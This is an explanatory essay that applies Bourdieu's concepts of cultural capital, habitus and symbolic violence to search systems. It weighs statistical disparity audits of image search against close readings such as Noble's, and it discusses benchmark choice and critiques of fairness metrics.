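# Using Bourdieu's theory of cultural reproduction to analyze bias in search systems

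## Bourdieu's theory of reproduction and how search systems work

Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) was a French sociologist who studied how class inequality lasts from one generation to the next in societies that no longer assign positions by birth. In *The Inheritors* (1964) and *Reproduction* (1970), he and Jean-Claude Passeron argued that schools contribute heavily to this inequality. They argued that teachers reward a culture that the children of educated families have already absorbed at home, and that nearly everyone involved mistakes the reward for a measure of talent. Some researchers have since applied the argument to search systems. The term here covers any system that answers a query by ranking, labeling, suggesting or writing content, including web search, image search and AI-written answers.

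### The argument about schools

Public schools in postwar France were formally open to every child, but results differed sharply by class. In the first year of secondary school, 76 percent of executives' children were at or above the expected grade for their age, while 64 percent of workers' children were behind. Bourdieu recalled in *Forms of Capital* (1986) that he first proposed cultural capital as a hypothesis to explain such gaps without appealing to natural aptitude, which was the usual explanation. Cultural capital is the knowledge, manners, taste, possessions and credentials that bring advantage because institutions value them. Bourdieu also contrasted his hypothesis with the economist Gary Becker's human capital theory, which treats schooling as an investment with a measurable return. He objected that economists counted the cost of schooling and the hours of study but missed what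 families pass on at home, and so took ability as a starting point when it was the product of an earlier investment.

In an invented example of this mechanism, Anne is a lawyer's daughter and Marc is a warehouse worker's son. Both are fifteen, have read the same novel with equal care, and give a ten-minute talk on it. Anne speaks without notes, qualifies her claims and makes a small joke about the ending. Marc has as much to say, but he hesitates, corrects his own grammar and uses words that do not quite fit. The teacher awards part of the mark for ease of expression, and gives Anne 16 out of 20 and Marc 11.

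The difference began long before the talk. Anne has heard people discuss books at dinner since she was small, and she learned from this without anyone setting out to teach her. Bourdieu stressed that this kind of learning takes time, and that a family with money can provide more of it by freeing a parent (he mentions the mother's free time in particular) and keeping a child in education longer. He thought the least inexact measure of cultural capital was the time spent acquiring it, as long as that includes the early years at home. Those years give Anne a head start, but they may be a double loss for Marc, because what he learned is far from what the school requires and he must spend more time correcting it.

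Schools contribute to reproduction largely through what they don't teach. In the essay "Cultural Reproduction and Social Reproduction" (1973), excerpted in New Learning Online's *Pierre Bourdieu on Cultural Capital*, Bourdieu argued that schools demand familiarity with the dominant culture without methodically teaching it. Anne and Marc's school, for example, gives no lessons in ease of expression. Only pupils who bring this familiarity from home can take full advantage of the teaching, so the school tends to confirm the inequalities with which its pupils arrive. Bourdieu supported this with figures on museum visits. Entry cost so little that price could hardly explain who came, yet attendance closely followed level of education. His interpretation, which goes beyond the figures themselves, was that people need a code to make sense of the pictures and that those without it stay away.

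Bourdieu (1991) found the same pattern in speech. *Language and Symbolic Power* treats an interview, a classroom discussion or a public ceremony as a kind of market, where some ways of speaking are valued more than others. John B. Thompson, who edited the book, summarizes the class differences. Upper-class speakers are fluent in these settings because they resemble the conditions in which those speakers learned to talk. Lower-middle-class speakers make an effort and over-correct themselves, which listeners can hear. Working-class speakers often fall silent, and their children tend to drop out of education or settle for vocational courses before anyone has excluded them.

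The teacher graded both talks on the same scale and favored neither pupil, so the marks look like a fair measure of each. Anne concludes that she is good at literature, and Marc concludes that he is not. In the terms of the 1973 essay, the school has converted a social hierarchy into an academic one, which makes it look like a hierarchy of gifts. Nobody planned this. The teacher believes in the marks as sincerely as the pupils do, and probably became a teacher because of good marks.

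Marks then become certificates, which affect the jobs people can get. Bourdieu's favorite illustration was the *concours*, the competitive examination by which the French state recruits. Candidates' performances differ by tiny steps, but the examiners must draw a line somewhere, so the last candidate to pass and the first to fail lead different lives despite performing almost equally well. When Anne and Marc have children of their own, again only one of the two families will have the books, the conversation and the free time. Bourdieu also made the historical claim that the more inheritance laws and attacks on hereditary privilege stop families from passing on advantage openly, the more families depend on this hidden way of doing so.

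Some working-class pupils do succeed. Bourdieu called them "miraculously elected" and argued that their success strengthens the system because it makes selection look open to all. This means that no individual success story can count against the theory, and only figures for whole classes over time could. Reay (2022), who traced the reception of *Reproduction*, reports that critics attacked the book from the start for its determinism and its pessimism about educational change, while others praised its analysis of how class domination works through education.

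### Bourdieu's terms

Cultural capital exists in three forms. The *embodied* form consists of lasting dispositions of mind and body, such as Anne's way of speaking. Bourdieu compared it to a muscular physique or a suntan because nobody can acquire it for someone else, and it is lost when its bearer dies. The *objectified* form consists of cultural goods, including books, paintings, dictionaries, instruments and machines. A family can hand these down like any other property, but an heir who receives a painting without the knowledge to appreciate it holds only the legal title. The *institutionalized* form consists of educational qualifications. A diploma has a guaranteed value whatever its holder remembers, whereas self-taught people may have to prove their competence again at any time.

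Besides cultural capital, Bourdieu described economic capital (money and property) and social capital (the resources a person can draw on through connections). People convert one form into another, giving something up in the process. For example, parents spend money on free time and schooling for their child, who later uses the diploma to earn a salary.

Any resource becomes *symbolic capital* when others recognize it as legitimate, for example as prestige or authority. Thompson retells a case from Bourdieu's fieldwork among the Kabyle, a Berber people of Algeria. A peasant family buys a second yoke of oxen after the harvest, saying that it needs them to tread out a plentiful crop, but sells them before the autumn plowing, when they would be of most use. Owning the oxen raises the family's standing in late summer, when families negotiate marriages. According to Bourdieu, cultural capital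 turns into symbolic capital especially easily because its origins are so hard to see. People who would ask who earned an inherited fortune hear an inherited way of speaking as a sign of intelligence.

*Habitus* is Bourdieu's word for lasting dispositions, formed by social conditions, that shape how a person perceives and acts. Children pick them up through many small corrections ("sit up straight") until they become second nature, and then carry them into situations where nobody taught them how to behave. Anne relied on what Bourdieu called a feel for the game, rather than calculating that a joke would please the teacher. The concept is meant to explain the many things people do without either obeying a rule or making a deliberate choice.

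A *field* is a social arena, such as art, science, politics or religion, in which agents with unequal capital compete over what counts as valuable. Each field has stakes that may look trivial to outsiders. Some participants want to preserve the existing order and others to overturn it, but all of them must believe that the competition is worth joining. Behavior results from the interaction between a habitus and a field. Thompson gives the example of a working-class student who talks freely among friends but may be lost for words at an elite college. Bourdieu argued that writers, priests and scholars compete mainly with one another, and that they serve the interests of groups outside the field only as a by-product of pursuing their own. An analyst who moves directly from a text to the class that benefits from it therefore overlooks the people who made it and the rivals they had in mind.

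*Symbolic power* is the power to impose classifications of the social world that people accept as natural: gifted and slow, correct and incorrect speech, serious art and entertainment. Bourdieu insisted that this power depends on a relation between those who exercise it and those who submit to it, and above all on a shared belief that the speaker has the right to speak, rather than on the words or symbols themselves. His best-known example comes from Béarn, a region of southwestern France. In September 1974 the mayor of Pau addressed a crowd in Béarnais, the local dialect, at a ceremony for a Béarnais poet. A newspaper reported that the audience, themselves native speakers, was greatly moved. Bourdieu explained that they were moved because everyone present took it for granted that official occasions call for French. The mayor, whose command of French nobody doubted, could gain credit by choosing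 the lower-status dialect. A peasant who spoke the same dialect and only fragments of French would have earned much less admiration.

*Misrecognition* makes this possible. It means mistaking a socially produced hierarchy for a neutral or natural fact, which is different from being ignorant of the hierarchy. Marc knows that his mark is lower than Anne's, and he accepts the scale used to grade them. But he doesn't see that the scale could have been different, or that it suits some families better than others. Bourdieu often pointed out that recognition and misrecognition are the same act here, because people recognize an authority as legitimate by failing to see that it is arbitrary.

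*Symbolic violence* is domination exercised in this gentle form, with the involuntary help of those who lose by it. Bourdieu first worked out the idea while studying gifts in Kabyle society, where a present too generous to repay puts the recipient under a lasting obligation that both sides experience as friendship. He and Passeron then extended it to teaching. The opening proposition of *Reproduction*, quoted from the English translation in the reading notes *RESC* (2010), defines all pedagogic action as symbolic violence because it is "the imposition of a cultural arbitrary by an arbitrary power." Pedagogic action includes upbringing in the family and lessons at school. A cultural arbitrary is a selection of meanings that belongs to a particular group and that no universal principle requires. The power is arbitrary because it rests on the balance of strength between groups. According to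 a passage in the French teaching handout *La « violence symbolique »*, Bourdieu and Passeron chose the word "violence" to break openly with the ordinary view of teaching as non-violent.

If all teaching is symbolic violence, however, the label cannot by itself distinguish a bad school from a good one or show that anyone has been harmed. The more informative claims in *Reproduction* are comparative. One of them, also in *RESC*, is that a society's dominant form of teaching corresponds most fully, though always indirectly, to the interests of its dominant groups, both in what it imposes and on whom.

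### Cultural reproduction and social reproduction

In his 1973 essay, Bourdieu defined the sociology of education as the study of how cultural reproduction and social reproduction relate. *Cultural reproduction* is the passing on of a dominant group's culture as the legitimate culture. *Social reproduction* is the persistence of unequal positions between groups over time. Earlier theories of education had tended to treat the two separately, describing schools as handing down a common heritage without addressing the class structure.

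Cultural reproduction and social reproduction can each occur without the other. If a school taught upper-class manners and literature so thoroughly that every pupil became equally fluent in them, it would reproduce that culture, and probably devalue others, while weakening the link between parents' and children's positions. If the rich left their estates to their children and nobody cared how anyone talked, positions would persist without help from culture. Bourdieu argued that the legitimate culture helps preserve unequal positions because families equip their children for it unequally, schools do not make up the difference, and people accept the outcome as deserved. If any of these conditions fails, we can infer little about social reproduction from evidence of cultural reproduction.

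Bourdieu was concerned mainly with class inequality. Thompson, a sympathetic editor, concedes that some readers may find Bourdieu's treatment of gender, ethnicity and relations between nations too thin. Research on search systems has often focused on gender and race, so it has had to extend the theory beyond the cases he built it for.

### How a search system works

A search system answers a query in a series of steps, most of which are finished before the user types anything. Suppose someone wants to know what to wear to a job interview.

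A search system can only draw on material it has already collected. A program called a crawler downloads pages from known web addresses, follows the links on them and repeats the process. Web authors first decide what to publish and in which language. A clothing chain may publish dozens of guides to interview dress, while a charity that lends suits to the unemployed may have a single page or none. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away. Engineers decide how often the crawler returns to a site and how much of it to fetch. The crawler may never find a page that nobody links to.

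Next the system builds an index that, like the one at the back of a book, lists the pages containing each word. Most modern systems also convert each page into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A page about "dressing to meet a recruiter" can then match the query even though they share almost no words. At this stage engineers also set the rules for discarding spam and choosing among near-identical copies of a page.

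Ranking puts the matching pages in order. A program scores each page using many signals, such as how well the text fits the query, how recent the page is, where the user is, and how many other pages link to it. Engineers choose the signals and define the goal. In large systems, they usually use machine learning to set the exact weight of each signal. A program adjusts the weights until the resulting order agrees with examples of good results.

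Those examples come from people. Companies pay quality raters to score sample results by written guidelines, and engineers use the scores to judge whether a proposed change improves the ranking. Users contribute through their clicks, mostly without knowing it. If people who ask about interview clothes keep choosing one guide, the system can treat that as a sign of quality. But people tend to click on whatever is near the top, so the old ranking partly shapes the data for the new one. Website owners also study what ranks well and rewrite their pages to match.

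Advertisers bid for places above or beside the ordinary results, and the system typically picks the winners by combining the size of the bid with an estimate of how likely users are to click. The job seeker therefore sees some results ranked by estimated relevance and others, normally labeled as paid, whose position depends partly on the advertiser's bid.

An image search system relies on words associated with pictures. Some come from the captions and surrounding text that web authors wrote. Others come from a model, a program trained on a large set of example images to label new ones. The people who build this set choose the categories, and annotators, often paid by the item, assign each picture to one. Many newer models learn from web pictures paired with captions, so web authors choose the words instead of annotators. If a search for "professional" returns a photograph of a dark suit but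 not one of a bright headscarf, the difference goes back to the words people put next to earlier pictures.

While the user is typing, the system may suggest ways to finish the query, such as "what to wear to a job interview for women." It draws these suggestions largely from earlier users' queries, taking account of popularity, location and recent trends. Staff write policies on which suggestions to suppress, such as slurs or accusations against named people.

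Many systems now also write an answer using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. Usually the system retrieves relevant pages by the steps above and passes extracts to the model, which writes a few sentences and often adds links. More people shape this step than any earlier one. Writers produced the training texts, developers chose which texts to include, and raters compared draft answers during later training and marked the better ones. Engineers wrote standing instructions on tone, length and the use of sources. The job seeker sees a short paragraph recommending, say, a plain jacket and closed shoes.

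Researchers who apply Bourdieu's theory to search systems compare them to schools. A teacher grades pupils by the standards of a culture that only some families pass on, and people take the grades as a measure of merit. Similarly, a search system orders and describes the world using material and judgments from people in particular social positions, but its users see the results as simply relevant. By analogy, users who accept those results as neutral would be helping to preserve unequal social positions.

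## Deciding whether a statistical audit is enough

The comparison with schools involves broad claims about where search results come from, how users interpret them and how they affect inequality. Many complaints about search are narrower. Someone who suspects that an image search shows too few women in a well-paid job can count the pictures without a theory of culture. In a disparity audit, researchers do this systematically by giving a system controlled inputs and reporting statistical differences between groups in its outputs.

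### How a disparity audit works

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) set the pattern for audits of image search in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They audited Google in July 2013 to find out whether the pictures returned for a job show women and men in the proportions in which they hold it.

Kay and colleagues first had to choose queries. They started with the 535 occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and dropped those that nobody would type into a search box, such as "miscellaneous media and communication workers," and those whose everyday names already indicate a gender, such as seamstress. All three authors had to agree on the wording when an official title needed interpretation, as when they turned "police and sheriff's patrol officers" into "police officer." They ended up with 96 queries.

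The choice of queries can change an audit's finding. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) summarizes earlier audits in which results for generic queries such as "person" favored men. In *Perceptions in Pixels*, Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) instead took 54,070 queries that 643 US residents had typed and selected those that didn't specify who should appear in the images. Both Google and Bing showed slightly more women than men for these queries, but the difference was not statistically significant. Fewer than 5 percent of the queries met this criterion, and over 30 percent of those concerned fashion, which earlier audits had hardly covered.

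Auditors next try to hold location and search history constant, since a system may adjust its results to either. For *Invisible in Search?* (2025), an audit of the pictures Google returns of Holocaust victims, researchers simulated 35 locations around the world through a virtual private network, checked that each address matched the declared place, and cleaned the browser after every query. Gleason and colleagues ran their queries from a single address in Boston without a user profile. These controls make results comparable, but the results may differ from what any particular user sees. Results also change over time, and *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes such content as dynamic and ephemeral. An audit therefore needs a date and saved copies.

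To collect the results, Kay and colleagues downloaded the top 100 images for each query. Gleason and colleagues saved about 50 but labeled only the top 15, because eye-tracking studies had found that users look mostly at the first three rows.

Someone must also code the people shown. Kay and colleagues paid three online workers per image to record whether it showed women, men, children or people of unclear gender, and accepted the majority's answer. They dropped "firefighter" because most of its pictures were dark silhouettes, which some workers had labeled male anyway. They also dropped "hairdresser" because the pictures mixed hairdressers with clients, and asking workers to pick out the hairdresser would have invited them to rely on the stereotype under study. The researchers kept 45 occupations and found no evidence that these differed from the full 535 in their mix of genders or ethnic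 groups.

This kind of coding records how people look to the coders. Gleason and colleagues' coders mostly agreed on gender, with scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The scores for skin tone were only 0.44 to 0.52, and the coders' own skin tone was correlated with the labels they chose.

### One count, several verdicts

The auditor then compares the count with another figure, called the *benchmark*. Suppose the top 100 results for some job each show one person, and 30 of these people are women. Women hold 27 percent of such jobs and make up half the population. They are also 47.1 percent of employed people in the United States, according to 2025 labor statistics. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), a paper introducing a set of AI-generated images, uses that last figure as a baseline.

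An auditor can report the difference between the count and the benchmark, or their ratio. A significance test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the pictures were random draws from a pool that matched the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Difference | Ratio | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of this job, 27% | +3 points | 1.11 | about 0.5 |
| Women's share of all employed people, 47.1% | −17.1 points | 0.64 | about 0.0006 |
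| Equal shares, 50% | −20 points | 0.60 | about 0.00006 |

Two auditors could count the same 30 pictures correctly, and one could report no sign that women are underrepresented while the other reports that they appear at 60 percent of the proper rate.

More data would make the estimated share of women more precise, but it would not settle the disagreement over whether that share ought to be 27 or 50 percent. With 100 pictures, the margin of error around 30 percent is about 9 points either way. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of AI image generators, gives a margin of 9.8 points for shares near one half and treats results within that distance of an even split as only indicative. An auditor would need over 1,700 pictures to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of 3 points. It is also unclear whether the test is valid for a single query, since the top 100 results are a ranked list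 and not a random sample. Serious audits therefore compare many queries.

Benchmarks that look factual involve choices too. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compares pictures of cleaners with a workforce that is 46 percent female, but that figure is a weighted average of janitors (about 29 percent women) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89 percent). The choice of country also matters. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorts occupations by Finnish statistics and notes that some would fall into a different group elsewhere. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), image generators exaggerated men's share of stereotypically male jobs by 11.94 percentage points compared with US figures, but by 8.48 compared with worldwide figures. For skin tone, Gleason and colleagues found no existing baseline and used the midpoint of a ten-step scale, 5.5, which does not describe any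 actual population.

Kay and colleagues saw a purpose in each benchmark. Leaving stereotypes exaggerated might please users most, matching the real workforce would help people form accurate beliefs, and showing equal numbers might weaken stereotypes over time. They declined to choose, but Gleason and colleagues explain why someone must. Under the definition they adopt, a biased system discriminates "systematically and unfairly," and judging unfairness requires a morally defensible baseline. In the example, the defender of 27 percent can say that pictures should inform users about the world as it is. The defender of 50 percent can reply that past exclusion produced the 27 percent, and that a system that repeats this figure presents the result of exclusion as the normal state of the job. That reply depends on a theory of how inequality persists, which needs its own evidence.

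### What the early audits found

Google's image results in 2013 underrepresented women only slightly, on average, compared with the real workforce. Kay and colleagues estimated that results for a job held equally by women and men would show about 45 percent women (95 percent confidence interval 38.9 to 48.2), although their reported odds ratio of 0.77 implies about 43.5 percent. They also tested for stereotype exaggeration, in which the results make a job dominated by one gender look even more so. The evidence for this was weaker, with a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Where both tendencies operated, they reinforced each other in male-dominated jobs and roughly canceled out in female-dominated ones. Some individual jobs were much further off than the average. *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington press release, reports that women were 11 percent of the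 people in pictures of CEOs but 27 percent of US CEOs.

The same paper reports ratings as well as counts. Raters judged pictures of people in a job's majority gender to be more professional and less inappropriate. The researchers noticed that many women in the "construction worker" results were sexualized caricatures and almost certainly not construction workers. They could not tell how much the ratings reflected such pictures and how much they reflected the raters' prejudices. In another experiment, people choosing a picture of a job for a presentation preferred pictures that fit the job's stereotype.

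A final experiment tested whether search results change beliefs. Participants estimated the share of women in various jobs, waited two weeks, saw a result page whose gender balance the researchers had altered, and estimated again. Their first estimates were quite accurate and largely determined the second. The page had a small effect. Replacing an all-male page with an all-female one would raise the estimate by about 7 percentage points. Participants gave their second estimates immediately after seeing the page, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Kay and colleagues also did not investigate whether the skew came from the pictures available on the web or from Google's ranking.

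Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) extended the method to 105 occupations and over 10,000 images by using software to identify gender. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, pictures of women tended to appear lower on the page. But by one measure the results looked more diverse than the workforce. One gender made up at least 80 percent of the workers in 38 percent of the jobs, while one gender predominated in only 21 percent of the searches.

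Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, repeated the comparison with 2020 workforce data and added race. They found little improvement on Kay and colleagues' figures for gender. A job with 50 percent women showed 42 percent women in the results, and a job with 22 percent people of color showed 16 percent. The shortfall is larger for women in percentage points (8 against 6) but larger for people of color as a proportion of their workforce share (27 percent against 16 percent). In a second study, the share of women and people of color in the results, together with viewers' own race and gender, affected viewers' impressions of a job and whether they felt they would belong in it.

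### The case for audits

Metaxa and colleagues could make the comparison over time because Kay and colleagues had described each step and published their data and code. Someone who distrusts an audit can run it again, and the design can be applied to new systems. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) adapted it to study imaginary workers described by four chatbots, using 41 occupations chosen to match earlier audits.

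Audits are also cheap, and outsiders can do them without a company's permission. Gleason and colleagues had a labeling budget of $4,500, which paid for a sample of 220 queries on two search engines. Their results were partly unexpected. No category of query differed detectably from the census share of women, which counts against the idea that image search favors men across the board. But over 80 percent of pictures showed people who looked 40 or younger, a strong skew that image search researchers had paid little attention to. Because audits can contradict what researchers suspect, they deserve some trust when they confirm it.

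Regulators and courts can use the results of a statistical audit. Goodman and Trehu note in *Algorithmic Auditing* that audits can be part of industry codes, a condition for immunity from liability, or a regulatory requirement, and that they can help enforce consumer protection law even where no rule requires them. But a count of who received a job advertisement fits discrimination law more easily than a count of faces in image results, because being left out of a picture does not by itself deprive anyone of a job.

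An audit can show whether a remedy worked, as long as the benchmark stays the same. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan criticizes the audit movement but credits it with some successes. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening program that disadvantaged women, and British police altered a tool that flagged people from poor neighborhoods too often. Narayanan thinks none of these changes would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

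These advantages depend on the quality of the audit. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that an inadequate audit can hide problems and make a badly designed system seem acceptable. It adds that this happens more easily because people don't agree on what an "algorithmic audit" is.

### What audits leave out

Some critics object to the reasoning behind measurements of bias. In *Language (Technology) Is Power*, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues (2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language software and found that many gave vague or inconsistent motives and did not explain why the behavior they measured was wrong. They urged researchers to state which behaviors are harmful, how and to whom, and to draw on scholarship about language and social hierarchy. An auditor can meet much of this demand by openly defending a benchmark, though few of the auditors discussed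 above do so. In an Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry that cites the survey, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane reports a further complaint, that fairness metrics offer a one-off technical answer to structural problems and leave out what is hard to quantify, such as differences in power and resources.

In *Where fairness fails* (2019), Anna Lauren Hoffmann traces such gaps to habits of thought in US discrimination law, including the search for a "bad actor." She draws on the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued in 1978 that US courts required victims to identify a blameworthy individual and a narrow chain of cause and effect, which left wider social conditions beyond the law's reach. Hoffmann argues that researchers who look for bad data or a bad algorithm repeat this reasoning, but blame a technical component instead of a person. Kinjal Dave makes a similar point about the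 word "bias" in an essay for the research institute Data & Society. The word comes from the psychology of individual perception, so applying it to an algorithm treats an institution as though it were a flawed person.

Hoffmann also criticizes the habit of considering one kind of disadvantage at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed that Black women lost discrimination cases partly because courts compared them with Black men on race and with white women on gender. The same can happen in a search audit. If 100 pictures include 50 women and 20 Black people, but all the Black people are men, separate counts of gender and race might both look acceptable even though no Black women appear. Auditors can fix this by counting combinations, as Gleason and colleagues did for gender and skin tone. Counting combinations does less to address Hoffmann's broader criticism that fairness research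 concentrates on the disadvantaged and on a short list of goods, such as rights, opportunities and wealth, without addressing the hierarchy that makes some groups advantaged. However, Hoffmann wrote only about American debates, and audits of pictures already go somewhat beyond that list, since being shown as a credible engineer is neither a right nor a form of wealth.

The effect of a disparity also depends on how people use the output. The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, illustrates this with two cases of alphabetical sorting. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically and ran short of teachers before reaching the end of the alphabet. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson also once supervised a university examination where alphabetical seating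 put about 80 students with Z surnames, all but one of them Asian, in one hall. That hall had the same desks, lighting and paper as the others, and nobody was disadvantaged. An auditor who recorded only the ethnic makeup of each group would have found a large disparity in both cases.

Narayanan goes further, arguing that fairness belongs to a whole system of decision-making, including the institution that runs it and the people it affects. Asking whether an algorithm is fair by its statistics alone is therefore close to a category error. His example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Even if the rates had been equal, he argues, people could still object to jailing anyone for a crime not yet committed,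 or to a score that defendants cannot challenge. Similarly, companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether it can identify good employees. Journalists found that adding a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video made one such program score the applicant much higher.

Narayanan also discusses the problem of choosing a benchmark for fairness. In 2016, white residents in the areas that journalists studied were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen neighborhoods by cost and efficiency. Narayanan observes that researchers can devise a definition of fairness to justify almost any gap they consider acceptable, so he would leave the choice of definition to democratic politics.

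Narayanan limits his essay to systems that make decisions about people, so his argument applies only partly to search. A risk score harms a defendant through what a judge does with it, but a demeaning results page may harm its reader directly. In that case, measuring the page comes closer to measuring the harm than he allows. His argument applies better to claims about hiring, schooling or pay, where much happens between the page and the outcome.

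### Reading particular results

Safiya Umoja Noble, an American information scholar, took a different approach in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). She examined individual result pages closely and asked who had made the material, who earned money from it and which older images it repeated. The best-known case began around 2010, when she searched Google for "black girls", hoping to find something that would interest her stepdaughter and nieces. Pornographic sites led the results. Noble explained this partly by money, since Google depends on advertising revenue and pornographers work hard to rank well, and partly by a long American history of portraying Black women as sexually available. Black girls themselves had little influence over what the search returned. The book also discusses a 2016 post by a teenager, Kabir Alli, which showed that an image search for "three black teenagers" returned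 police mugshots, while one for "three white teenagers" returned smiling stock photographs.

One saved page is enough to prove that a system produced a given result, and some results are objectionable even if they occur once. Close reading can also reveal problems that counting can miss. An auditor who coded only race and gender on Noble's page would have recorded full representation of Black women and missed the pornography. Noble's explanation of the page needs further support, though, because the history of racist imagery and the market for pornography would exist whether or not they caused this ranking.

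Readings of chosen pages also cannot establish how often search engines return biased results. They do not show how many similar queries returned harmless results, how many people saw the bad ones, or how consistently other groups fared better. Birhane's encyclopedia entry credits Noble with establishing that search engines "often" reproduce racism, sexism and economic inequity, but supporting a claim about frequency requires a sample of searches.

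Existing audits can leave out the queries where bias is a concern. Gleason and colleagues removed 659 queries, 15 percent of those they had provisionally identified as open, because software flagged the results as sexual and they didn't want to expose paid labelers to them. They also excluded queries that name a race or gender, because those queries determine who will appear. Both rules would have excluded "Black girls," which returned sexualized results when Noble searched for it. Yet Black participants were much more likely than others to include the word "Black" in their queries, perhaps because they otherwise had trouble finding pictures of people like themselves. Gleason and colleagues acknowledged that sexualized results deserve a separate audit.

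Noble reports that by August 2012, after Google updated its ranking, pornography no longer led the results for "black girls," but searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned sexualized material. In July 2020, Leon Yin and Aaron Sankin of The Markup, a news outlet, found that a Google tool that suggests search phrases to advertisers still offered mostly pornographic ones for "Black girls," "Latina girls" and "Asian girls." It suggested no phrases at all for "White girls." Google blocked these suggestions after the reporters asked about them. Anyone who repeats Noble's search today is therefore testing a different system, and the original finding rests on dated screenshots. A researcher could check whether the underlying problem remains by running the same phrase for many groups at regular intervals and counting the sexual results. This would be a disparity audit with queries drawn from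 Noble's reading.

### When a theory is needed

Narayanan's thought experiment about COMPAS also works as a practical test for search. Before starting, a researcher can imagine that the count exactly matches the benchmark and ask whether the complaint would disappear. If it would, an audit is enough. Questions that pass this test include whether women's share of pictures of engineers matches their share of working engineers, whether Bing comes closer to that figure than Google, whether results differ between two cities, and whether last year's update narrowed the gap. The people involved must agree on the benchmark, or at least accept a report that compares the result with several benchmarks.

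If the complaint would remain even after a perfect count, the researcher needs other evidence and some theory of what to look for. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes six ways of auditing an online system, each suited to different questions. For example, auditors can read the code to find out what goal a system optimizes, or use surveys and interviews to record users' experience. Even with these methods, auditors need some idea of which goals or experiences matter. They would be asking about the society that produces and uses the results if they wanted to know why the system treats one kind of picture as typical, whether users take the results as neutral, and whether any of this affects who gets which job.

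An image search for "professional" could return 50 women and 50 men of every skin tone, in the proportions an auditor wanted, all wearing dark suits. An audit of gender and skin tone would find no disparity. Someone who wears a headscarf or overalls to work may still ask who decided that professionals look like this, and no official statistic provides a benchmark for how a professional should dress.

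## Stating claims about a search system that evidence could refute

An audit tests a claim that can be false, because the count may match the benchmark. Critics who say that an image search "reproduces the dominant culture" when it returns dark suits for "professional" do not always say which results would show that they are wrong. Researchers can fix this before they collect any data by deciding what part the search system plays in Bourdieu's theory, and then dividing the broad accusation into narrower claims that different kinds of evidence could support or refute.

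### Placing the algorithm in the theory

Bourdieu wrote little about technology, and his theory has no obvious place for algorithms. Researchers have treated algorithms as agents with their own habitus, as sources of power over many fields, and as institutions like the school. The choice affects where they look for evidence.

The sociologist Massimo Airoldi has developed the idea of the algorithm as an agent most fully. In *Machine Habitus* (2021), he argues that learning systems take part in social life and that habitus explains how they behave. He uses the term *machine habitus* for the cultural dispositions that such a system acquires from data and feedback. Reviewing the book in *Science & Technology Studies*, Rödl describes how a machine acquires them. Engineers first set the system up for a purpose, which Airoldi compares to a person's genes. Training on a large, general body of data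 then gives it a practical sense of what is relevant, much as a child picks up habits at home. Once in use, it adapts to particular people. In web search, these steps would roughly be choosing the goal of the ranking, fitting the weights to raters' examples, and adjusting the results to a user's location and history.

Airoldi's favorite illustration is a chatbot that two artists, Salvatore Iaconesi and Oriana Persico, pushed through the streets of Rome in a stroller. He explains in ADM+S Centre's *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that it had no general training data and learned to talk only from the residents of Torpignattara, a multicultural and rather poor district. It therefore picked up the speech of a particular social setting along with Italian. Airoldi thinks that researchers who look only for bias miss most of what the chatbot learned, just as a sociologist who studied only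 people's prejudices would miss the rest of their culture. The example illustrates the idea, but comparing the chatbot with an identical one that learned to talk in a wealthy district would provide better evidence.

The book calls this social shaping of machine learning "culture in the code." It calls the influence of algorithms on society "code in the culture," and the two form a loop. When Airoldi studied YouTube around 2015, the site treated videos as related if many people watched them in the same session. He had read that about 70 percent of views came through these recommendations. YouTube was therefore predicting behavior that its own recommendations had largely produced.

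Airoldi also classifies encounters between users and machines on two dimensions. Information asymmetry is high when a system holds a lot of data about a user who understands little of how it works. Cultural alignment is high when the outputs fit the user's existing outlook. Suppose a search engine with years of data on its users recommends dark suits for job interviews. The engine reinforces the habits of a banker's son who already wears them. A woman who had planned to wear an embroidered dress may change her mind without knowing why she saw suits, which Airoldi would call transformation. If the engine had no data on her and she understood how it ranks pages, she and the engine would have produced any useful result together. Another page of suits would disappoint her, which Airoldi calls disillusionment.

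*Algorithmic meta-capital*, a conceptual paper from 2020, focuses more on how algorithms affect competition between people. Bourdieu used "meta-capital" for the state's power over other fields and the forms of capital within them. The state exercises much of this power through schools, where people form habits that they carry into every field. In 2003 the media scholar Nick Couldry extended the idea to the mass media, arguing that media exposure brings prestige in almost any field, including academic research. *Algorithmic meta-capital* extends it again, to the algorithms that select what people see. These algorithms make some topics and views look important. They also make visibility a condition of prestige, so people must learn how to become visible to them.

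The paper's example is Google Scholar, which ranks articles partly by how often others have cited them. Researchers are more likely to cite what they see first, so well-known authors become easier to find and collect further citations. Researchers can also find published advice on choosing titles with the ranking in mind.

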